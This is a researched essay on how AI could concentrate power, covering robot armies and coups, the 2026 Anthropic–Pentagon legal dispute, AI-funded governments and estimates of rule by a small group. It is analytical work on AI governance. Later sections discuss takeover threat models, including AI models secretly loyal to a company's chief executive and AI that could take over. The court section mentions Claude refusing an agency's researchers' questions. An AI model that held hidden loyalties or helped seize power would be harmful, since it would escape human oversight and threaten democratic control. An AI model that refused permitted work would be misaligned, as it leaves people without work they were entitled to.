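Dictators have long protected themselves by dividing their forces. Coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who set up presidential guards and militarised police outside the army's command, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D'état*, which discusses the work of political scientist Erica De Bruin. But this can backfire. *Military Defection* (Dahl, 2016) found that security forces were more likely to abandon rulers who had used many such precautions.

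Why a ruler divides the forces seems to matter. Dworschak distinguishes creating parallel units, which tends to cause resentment, from giving each unit its own speciality, which makes defection less likely. Peace Science Digest reports that in an average country, the estimated likelihood of defection is 76% when security forces are minimally specialised and 14% when they are moderately specialised. So some rulers can already make refusal much rarer without automating their forces.

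Robots could still look like a better solution, because a ruler could have a strong army without giving anyone a chance to betray him. Hill and Gerras expect authoritarian governments to be drawn to autonomous weapons for this reason, and also because they fear the United States and have too few young men to recruit. China has at least some of these motives. In October 2025 its Communist Party expelled He Weidong, a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces, officially for corruption. A leader who has to keep removing his top generals may well want to depend on fewer of them.

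*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on an online forum, compares robot soldiers to imperial police, whom rulers often recruited from a different ethnic group so that they would feel less sympathy for the people they had to control. The essay also suggests that democracy spread partly because guns made ordinary men valuable in war. One reader objected that pikemen and gunpowder had beaten mounted knights by about 1500, long before most of Europe became democratic. The comparison with imperial police doesn't depend on that history, and dictators have long wanted forces that feel less sympathy for the people they control.

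A robot army would give a dictator new people to fear, because engineers would have to write its software, hold its passwords and install its updates. There would be far fewer of them than the soldiers they replaced, so a ruler could watch them more closely, but a handful of them might be able to do what once took a whole division. A dictator who bought his robots abroad would also have to trust the government of the country that made them. The most suspicious rulers might prefer human generals, because they already know how to bribe and threaten them.

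If autocracies automated their forces, democracies would feel pressure to follow for ordinary military reasons, and they would also want fewer of their soldiers to die. Neither motive requires machines that obey one person, but a government that automated in a hurry could still end up with them, because "obey the president" is much easier to program than "obey the president unless the order is unlawful".

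## Who sets the limits on military AI?

Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so they have some say in how militaries use them. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, fought publicly and in court over how much say a company should have. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting machines kill without human control. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use the models for any lawful purpose.

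### From contract to blacklist

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users had always banned both uses. The Pentagon did not object at first, and it gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

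Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans. It couldn't read the Pentagon's prompts, and it couldn't change a model or switch it off once the Pentagon had installed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude, and the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services.

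Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would cut it off from military work as a "supply chain risk". He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic provide Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

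Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on a memo by Emil Michael, the official negotiating with the company. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

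### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Section 3252, which grew out of worries in 2010 about tampering with military computer systems, applies when an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert such a system. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on government purchasing, applies when "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

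On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's boycott and the Section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and buy from another supplier. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Fox News, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. The court also thought Anthropic had raised "substantial challenges" and agreed to hear the case quickly.

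According to MeriTalk, the combined effect was that defence contractors couldn't use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it for other work, and other government agencies could keep using it.

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond first. She also found that Section 3252 addresses covert sabotage, not open refusal of a contract term. Congress had required the secretary to explain to its committees which milder measures he had considered, but Hegseth's six identical letters left this out. The government conceded that no law authorised his boycott. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers.

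Michael responded that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because Lin's ruling didn't cover the designation under the 2018 law. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld that designation two to one.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
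| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, 2–1 (25 September) |
| Effect in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force |

The difference between the laws explains much of the split. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes the majority's view that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority didn't dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law also required malice.

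But the courts also interpreted similar events differently. The D.C. Circuit cited evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. Lin described what appears to be the same incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit also relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would break its terms. Lin found that an executive had questioned one use of Claude when talking to a software supplier, and that Amodei had then assured the Pentagon the company didn't object.

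The D.C. Circuit majority and Lin also disagreed about the motive for the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed it to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with the company's public advocacy. Lin pointed to a memo in which Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that the government said it feared Anthropic would secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If that was the concern, accepting the Pentagon's clause wouldn't have resolved it.

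By then the government had given up its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority considered it enough that the company trained Claude and could, in theory, send updates. This reasoning could also affect other AI companies. Unlike a missile manufacturer, an AI company can build its moral views into its product by training a model to refuse certain tasks. Even a company that trained its models to refuse only unlawful orders might face the same legal risk, because a model could mistake a lawful order for an unlawful one.

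Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

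### The government's case

Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Department of War, "not a tech company". Almost everyone who believes in civilian control would accept that as a general principle. Boeing doesn't choose which countries American bombers attack. If every AI supplier could write its own list of forbidden missions, officers might have to follow a dozen lists written by unelected people.

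Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, gives a careful version of the argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Soldiers who have come to depend on a system could die if its maker withholds it or attaches new conditions, even if the maker intends no harm.

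This also partly answers Lin's argument that the government's continued interest in Anthropic's products was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. A military can need a supplier and still distrust it, and the more it needs the supplier, the more a refusal would hurt. The Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

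Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's bans. This is the most worrying detail for civilian control, because a commander who has to phone a supplier during an attack is in effect sharing command with it. Lin saw this as an offer to make the bans more flexible and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. Even so, a flexible ban could give a company more influence over a particular battle than a rigid one, because its executives would have to decide whether to grant an exception for that battle.

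The government's case is weaker on democratic checks. Voters elect Congress as well as the president, and both have to obey the law. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, often in secret. For years the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, collected records of most Americans' phone calls. A secret court had approved the programme, and the public learned about it only from a leak in 2013. Two years later a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorised it. A supplier that had agreed to all lawful uses would have had little reason to object before the ruling.

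### The company's case

Anthropic had different reasons for its bans on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be disastrous. A manufacturer that warns a customer against a dangerous use of its product isn't claiming authority over the customer. But the objection about reliability should weaken as models improve, whereas better AI strengthens the company's objection to surveillance.

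Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Location data is one example. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a long record of someone's movements from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar information, and in 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden that it bought such data and didn't believe it needed a warrant. Human analysts have time to follow only a few people this way, but an AI system could study everyone in the database and combine their movements with other records.

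This may explain why the two sides couldn't agree on a ban on mass surveillance of Americans, even though the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in it, "which is illegal". If mass surveillance means only illegal surveillance, a promise to obey the law already rules it out, but Anthropic was worried about surveillance that might be legal.

The refusal did little direct damage to civilian control, because Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He also said that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. Declining to sell a product is very different from sabotaging it after the sale. The distinction is less clear if the buyer can't replace the product quickly, and Hegseth allowed six months for the switch.

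Anthropic's position raises a problem for democracy because nobody elected its executives. They may hold views about government that many voters reject, and they can change their rules without asking anyone. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all loosened earlier safety commitments. Anthropic went public on 19 November at a value of almost $2 trillion, and its new shareholders may care more about Pentagon contracts than about the surveillance of Americans. Executives who can refuse to support repression can also refuse to support the lawful defence of an ally, and some might use their control of AI to seek power for themselves.

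A public refusal can still help democratic checks, as an official's resignation can, because Congress and voters learn that someone with inside knowledge sees a problem. Lin's ruling was largely about protecting this kind of warning. Anthropic estimated that the measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and billions of dollars in 2026. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. A group of 38 people who work in AI told the court that such treatment would discourage experts from discussing the risks openly.

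The Pentagon could have protected its authority without doing this. Everyone in the dispute, including Lin, agreed that it could stop buying Claude. Thayer might reply that Anthropic would still have reached military systems through other contractors. Lin thought ordinary purchasing rules could probably deal with that, and that the Pentagon hadn't explained why they were inadequate.

### The rules Congress hasn't written

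When Congress has set no rule, "lawful" can mean whatever the Pentagon currently allows itself to do. The main American policy on autonomous weapons is a Pentagon directive that calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, and a defense secretary can rewrite it. A law passed in 2023 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about changes to the directive but doesn't require Congress's consent.

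Congress has come closer to acting on data purchases. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate didn't pass it. The government could fairly argue that a company shouldn't use a contract to impose a limit that Congress considered but didn't enact. Anthropic could answer that it has no duty to sell a tool for every activity Congress hasn't banned.

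Both arguments are reasonable, and both support legislation. Blanche and Thayer say elected officials should decide how the military uses AI, and members of Congress are elected officials. If current law is out of date, as Anthropic says, only Congress can update it for every supplier at once. A statute would meet the government's objection to private vetoes without letting the executive branch set all its own limits. Until Congress passes one, a contract may be the only limit that the Pentagon can't change by itself, and the Pentagon can avoid that limit by choosing another supplier.

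### When other suppliers say yes

Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers to choose from, and at least one leading company, OpenAI, soon agreed to work with him. OpenAI said its deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

Some simple arithmetic shows how little one company's refusal can achieve. If k suppliers have good enough models and each would refuse a particular use with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that they all refuse is

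r^k.

If four suppliers are each 70% likely to refuse the Pentagon's terms and decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is only about 24%, so the Pentagon would probably find a willing supplier. In practice the companies don't decide independently. They have all seen what happened to Anthropic, which gives them a reason to accept the terms, although a joint public stand might make each of them more willing to refuse.

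If one company had such a decisive AI advantage that no other company's model would do, k in the same formula would be 1, and the chance of a refusal that the Pentagon couldn't get around would rise to 70%. If that company were Anthropic, it would be much closer to having the veto that Hegseth accused it of wanting. The government would then have a far better reason to compel the company, but it would also gain far more power by doing so.

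### Starlink in Ukraine

A private company, Elon Musk's SpaceX, had already controlled a military capability during the war in Ukraine. Days after Russia invaded in February 2022, SpaceX began supplying terminals for Starlink, its satellite internet service. Ukrainian forces soon depended on the service to communicate and to control drones.

In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet in Crimea and asked Elon Musk to provide Starlink coverage there. He refused, saying later that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) originally stated that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage during the attack, but Isaacson corrected this after Musk said coverage had not been active there. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown elsewhere during a Ukrainian counteroffensive,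 also in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

Musk may have been right to worry about escalation, but he made a decision that a government would normally make. Ukraine's elected leaders couldn't overrule him, and they had no comparable service available. Blanche's principle fits this case better than Anthropic's, because Musk controlled a live service and could decide about a single attack within hours. Anthropic set out its two bans in advance and had no way to enforce them once the Pentagon had installed Claude.

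If the military used models running on an AI company's own computers, the company could cut off access during an operation, or threaten to, much as Musk could with Starlink. The Pentagon therefore has good reason to insist on its own copy of a model and a guaranteed period of service before relying on it. In June 2023 it confirmed that it had contracted with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, so the service no longer depended entirely on Musk's goodwill. Such a contract can protect soldiers from a sudden shutdown without requiring the supplier to accept every use that the government considers lawful.

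## Would a government funded by AI still depend on its citizens?

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and do the work that makes a country rich enough to tax, and no government has ever been able to replace its population. That gives citizens some power over their rulers even between elections. If AI did most of the work, a government could raise its money from a few companies and run its offices with software. Citizens might then have little to bargain with except their votes.

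### Why rulers share power

King Charles I of England dissolved Parliament in 1629 and ruled without it for 11 years, living on customs duties, fines and a levy called ship money. In 1640 he had to call Parliament again because he couldn't afford to fight a rebellion in Scotland.

The argument about AI is that rulers share power partly because they need their citizens' taxes and labour, and AI could replace both. Citizens would then lose bargaining power, even if elections continued.

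*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed version of this argument. It claims that people influence a state openly, by voting and protesting, and indirectly, because the state relies on their work and cooperation. For example, authoritarian governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education because they needed educated workers, and both countries became democracies about two generations later.

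This influence could fade without anyone planning a coup. Governments might replace officials with AI because it is cheaper, or because a rival country is doing the same. Elections would carry on, but politicians would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean. Companies that profited from replacing workers could spend some of the profits lobbying against laws to stop them. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction, but a much milder version would still be bad for democracy.

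A government that taxes wages has a financial reason to build schools, because educated people earn more. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) predicts that governments and companies will lose their financial reason to invest in people once AI can do their jobs. Parents might still prefer human teachers, but the government would get no financial return from paying those teachers.

Fear of revolt matters too. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that elites have often extended the vote to avoid a revolution, because they could have broken a mere promise of higher welfare spending once the danger passed. Automation could make elites less afraid of the public, since strikes would do little damage and machines could help suppress protests. It could also give elites more to lose from democracy, because people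 living mainly on welfare would probably vote for large payments.

Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews research on why democracy spread and concludes that AI threatens it mainly by automating labour and increasing inequality. But he notes a weakness in the argument about education. Schooling takes decades to pay off and its benefits are widely spread, so an individual factory owner had little to gain from paying for it. Economic need only partly explains why rulers gave people rights.

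American retirees are another difficulty for the argument. Most do no paid work, yet politicians rarely cut Social Security, the public pension, because they fear losing retirees' votes. Elections can clearly protect people whose labour the government doesn't need. It is less clear that they could protect a whole population in that position, because retirees live among workers who expect to claim the same pension.

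### What oil has done to democracy

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing many people. Political scientists call them rentier states because they rely on rents, or income from owning something valuable such as an oil field. If rulers share power because they need taxpayers, oil states should be less democratic than similar countries without oil.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil exports make countries less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He compared each country's democracy score, from 0 to 10, with the value of its oil exports as a share of the economy five years earlier. He allowed for the country's income, its previous score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A one-standard-deviation increase in oil dependence (roughly, a typical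 difference between countries) lowered the score by about half a point over five years. A country as dependent on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the argument about dependence, because they employ more people than oil does and bring the government less money. Ross suggested that oil lets a ruler keep taxes low and spend generously, pay for more soldiers and police, and get rich without the educated, specialised workforce that has demanded democracy elsewhere. A government funded by AI might be able to do all of these.

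But oil states differ from other countries in many ways, and oil may not be the reason they are less democratic. When Ross used a method that essentially compares each country only with itself at other times, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant.

Haber and Menaldo (2008) made that kind of comparison in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*. Using much longer historical records, they found no sign that depending on oil or minerals undermined democracy. The version they published in 2011 used data from 1800 to 2006. They concluded that at least 45 of 53 resource-reliant countries had either benefited politically from their resources or shown no effect.

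Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that each side was partly right. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democracies more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted as oil producers only countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person a year, the difference was fivefold. The effect after 1980 also remained when they compared countries with their own past. Many of the 53 countries had become more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo said, but countries without oil had made much more progress.

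Andersen and Ross think oil started to hold back democracy because governments gained control of the profits. Until the late 1960s, a handful of Western companies took most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. In the 1970s the governments of those countries nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms.

This suggests that a government that owned the leading AI systems would be a greater danger than one that taxed private AI companies. However, the evidence is mostly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships, whereas an American government that became rich from AI would start out as a democracy.

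### Norway and its limits

Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service, reliable courts and a critical press long before it found oil in 1969. It has stayed democratic, although oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue. Its oil fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

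Oil may even help democracy under some conditions. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, the political scientist Thad Dunning showed that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours. He explains this by arguing that oil can pay for public spending, so the rich have less reason to fear that voters will tax them. AI might not have this benefit, because its owners would be the rich people whom voters might want to tax.

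Existing institutions don't guarantee a good outcome either. Venezuela had elected governments from 1958 and large oil revenues, but Presidents Hugo Chávez and Nicolás Maduro dismantled its democracy in this century.

Norway is a good test of what happens when a democratic government gets easy money from oil, but not of what happens when it no longer needs workers. Norway still needs people to teach children and police the streets, and most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay high taxes. Their government therefore depends on them almost as much as other governments depend on their citizens. AI could remove much of that dependence by doing their work.

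A government that doesn't need its people may still look after them. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog comparing Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two dictatorships with similar resource income per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which was serious in Oman. But Omanis got hospitals, not the power to remove their ruler, so a government that used AI profits to make everyone comfortable wouldn't necessarily be democratic.

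### What would change in the American budget?

The US government collected about $5.23 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year. Individual income taxes brought in about $2.66 trillion and payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, about $1.75 trillion. Together they made up 84% of the total, compared with about 9% from corporate income tax.

People also pay income tax on dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares, so suppose two-thirds of individual income tax comes from wages. Taxes on work then raise about $3.5 trillion. If labour's share of national income halved while total income and tax rates stayed the same, those taxes would raise about $1.76 trillion less, and taxes on AI profits would have to replace that revenue.

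| Share of federal receipts (rounded) | 2025 | Labour's share halved |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 67% | 34% |
| Other individual income tax | 17% | 17% |
| Taxes on AI profits | Close to 0% | 34% |
| Corporate tax and everything else | 16% | 16% |

Individual income and payroll taxes would fall from 84% of receipts to about half. The government would rely on AI for revenue slightly more than Norway relies on oil, but much less than Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75% of its revenue from oil.

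The gap in tax revenue wouldn't be especially hard to fill. Labour receives about 60% of American output, or roughly $18 trillion a year, and half of that, $9 trillion, would move from workers to the owners of AI. A tax of about 20% on that $9 trillion would be enough, and the federal corporate tax rate is already 21%. The government could keep its income, but far more of it would come from companies that a few people might control.

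A simple model shows what citizens would lose. Suppose they demand something that would cost the government g. If it refuses, they can withhold a share s of the taxes on work, T. The government also has to spend k on controlling protests, and losing votes at the next election costs it v. It gives in if

g < sT + k + v.

Suppose that strikes and tax refusal could stop 30% of the taxes on work, which is about 20% of the government's budget today and would be 10% once labour's share has halved. If automation also cuts the cost of controlling protests from 5% of the budget to 1%, the pressure that citizens can apply outside elections falls from 25% to 11%. If refusing a demand would also lose votes that the government values at 20% of the budget, it will still accept any demand that costs less than 31%.

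Much of the disagreement is about whether v would stay above zero. A president considering cancelling an election today has to worry about strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who might refuse to help. If those worries went away, the election would be easier to cancel or rig, and v could fall to zero.

### How close is this?

The United States in 2026 is nowhere near this situation. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no general loss of jobs. They did find that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, which is a serious problem for young workers.

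AI revenue is growing very fast from a small base. In August, Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) reported annualised revenues that add up to about $105 billion. If half of that were taxable profit, which is generous because both companies spend so much on computing, a 21% tax would raise about $11 billion. That is 0.2% of federal receipts, and filling the gap in the example would take about 160 times as much. Other businesses that used AI would pay part of the tax, but they would also have to earn far more from it than they do now.

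Labour's share might not fall by half even if AI became better than people at every job. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, point out that wages could stay high as long as there was more valuable work than AI could do. Suppose a chip can earn $100 an hour doing research, and can do bookkeeping as fast as a person. Its owner would rather pay someone up to $100 an hour to keep the books than take the chip away from research. Once there were enough chips for both jobs, the owner would pay a person no more than the cost of running another chip. People could also lose out if AI competed with them for scarce land or energy.

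Gradual scenarios may also assume too little disruption. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that they combine uninterrupted progress in AI with a steady loss of human power. But millions of people without wages would buy less from the companies automating their jobs, and they could still vote. A recession or a political backlash might interrupt the process long before the government stopped needing workers.

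### When companies hold the money

A president who controlled AI profits directly could pay for police and supporters without anyone else's approval. If private companies held the profits, the government would still need cooperation, but it might need it only from a few shareholders and executives. They could use their money to influence elections and the laws that apply to them. Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026) argues that companies controlling the main AI models are starting to gain the power to set rules, a power that governments largely kept in earlier industrial eras.

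AI companies and their investors already spend money on American politics. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards. The industry could afford far more. If OpenAI and Anthropic spent 1% of their August revenue rate on politics, they would contribute about $2 billion over a two-year election cycle, compared with the roughly $16 billion that all donors and groups spent on the 2024 federal elections.

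Money doesn't reliably buy votes, though. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own on the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. Money probably buys more influence over technical rules that few voters follow, including many AI regulations. Anthropic and the backers of Leading the Future have supported opposing sides, so their spending partly cancels out. That would change if one company got far ahead of the others, or if the companies all opposed the same tax.

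AI companies could also threaten to move abroad. Von Knebel discusses research suggesting that elites accept democracy more easily when they can move their wealth abroad, because this limits how much voters can tax them. A data centre is hard to move, but a company can quickly copy a model to another country. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind its rivals. A government in a race therefore has a reason to let AI companies keep more of their profits, while one with a secure lead could tax them more easily.

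### Could voters claim the wealth?

The main reply to the whole argument is that voters wouldn't accept poverty in a rich country. Goldstein and Salib expect them to demand higher taxes on AI and larger payments to the public. If most people lost their jobs, a majority would make those demands. If the payments were large enough, people would still be the economy's main customers, and companies would still have to make what they wanted.

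Goldstein and Salib also think the comparison with oil states is misleading. Rentier state theory described governments that lived on money from abroad and needed only a few citizens to collect it. Taxes on AI would come from owners at home, who could refuse to pay or shut down production. If many people owned AI, the government would depend on many people. Even if one company owned all of it, a majority could vote to tax the company heavily or take it over.

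This is a good reply as long as elections still decide who governs. It is weaker if they don't, because an owner's power to withhold taxes doesn't help citizens who own nothing. A single company that produced most of the country's wealth could bargain with the president directly, and the two might agree to ignore everyone else. If the government took the company over, the president would control the profits, as rulers did in the oil states after the 1970s, so public ownership would help democracy only if the public could still remove the people who manage it.

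AI wealth is not yet large enough to replace wages. Anthropic's value of almost $2 trillion comes to about $5,900 per American, which would pay about $235 a year at a 4% return. A US fund as large per person as Norway's would need about $100 trillion. But if labour's share of income fell by half, $9 trillion a year would move to AI owners. That is about $26,000 per American, more than many people now earn. Whether people received much of it would be a political decision.

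Alaska shows how such a decision can change. In 1976, the year before its main oil pipeline opened, voters amended the state constitution to create a permanent fund for part of the oil revenue. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that residents had no automatic right to the rest.

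## How likely is rule by a small group?

Some researchers have tried to estimate how likely AI is to let a small group rule everyone else. In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an article for Forethought's newsletter, a writer who posts as nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future.

The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. Anyone who doubts either assumption needs a lower figure. Suppose superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, and a 50% chance of being obedient if it does. The chance of ending up under a small group in this way is then

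0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 ≈ 9%.

The other 91% isn't all good news, since it includes futures in which AI obeys nobody.

Opinions about the first assumption vary a lot. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-Enabled Coups*, sees perhaps a 50% chance that AI progress will become explosive within five years (ECPS's *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*). Paul Christiano thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year (*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, 2026). But he also thinks AI would have roughly a 50% chance of taking over if companies built it as fast as they could (80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). On his view, a faster arrival makes obedience less likely, so if the first assumption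 holds, the second is less likely to.

The limit of 25 people allows for more than one ruler. If the leaders of the United States and China divided the world between them and nobody else had a say, that would count as rule by a small group, even if each could still destroy the other with nuclear weapons.

### Why heads of government carry most of the risk

Presidents and other national leaders account for more than half of the 23%. The two routes that contribute the most are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a top AI company. Routes through a company leader add up to only about 8%.

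Autocracies could account for more of the risk of rule by a small group than democracies, even if they are less likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Chinese models are about seven months behind, but China's top political body, the Politburo Standing Committee, has seven members, so if China gained such an advantage, fewer than 25 people would probably control it from the start. Suppose, for illustration, that democracies have a 45% chance of gaining the advantage and autocracies a 15% chance. If a small group would capture it 20% of the time in a democracy and 90% of the time in an autocracy, the chance of rule by a small group is 9% through a democracy and 13.5% through an autocracy.

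A democratic leader trying to seize power would have to overcome resistance from courts, voters and soldiers. An alliance with an AI company could help by combining the leader's troops and legal authority with the company's models and engineers. Stead and Hobbs point out that heads of state have always needed generals and senior officials, and company leaders have needed boards and executives, but that loyal AI systems could let both manage without them.

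Subordinates may resist being bypassed. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Officials disliked being watched, and their pressure led local governments to begin abandoning the system in 2019.

nonplus gives company leaders a low probability mainly because their own governments could stop them. Officials can watch a company gain power and step in before it has too much. Wang and Gewirtz recount how China did something similar in 2020, when the authorities cancelled the public offering of Ant Group, a finance company, after Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma publicly criticised Chinese regulators. The American government has been less effective. It blacklisted Anthropic in 2026, but a judge blocked part of the punishment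 and the company still reached a value of almost $2 trillion. The laws that stop a president from punishing critics can also make it harder for the government to restrain a company that has become dangerous.

A government also has to notice the danger in time. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenarios, calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become dictator. If a company's models were secretly loyal to its chief executive, officials might not recognize the threat until they depended on the company. If such loyalties would be hard to detect, the 8% estimate is too low.

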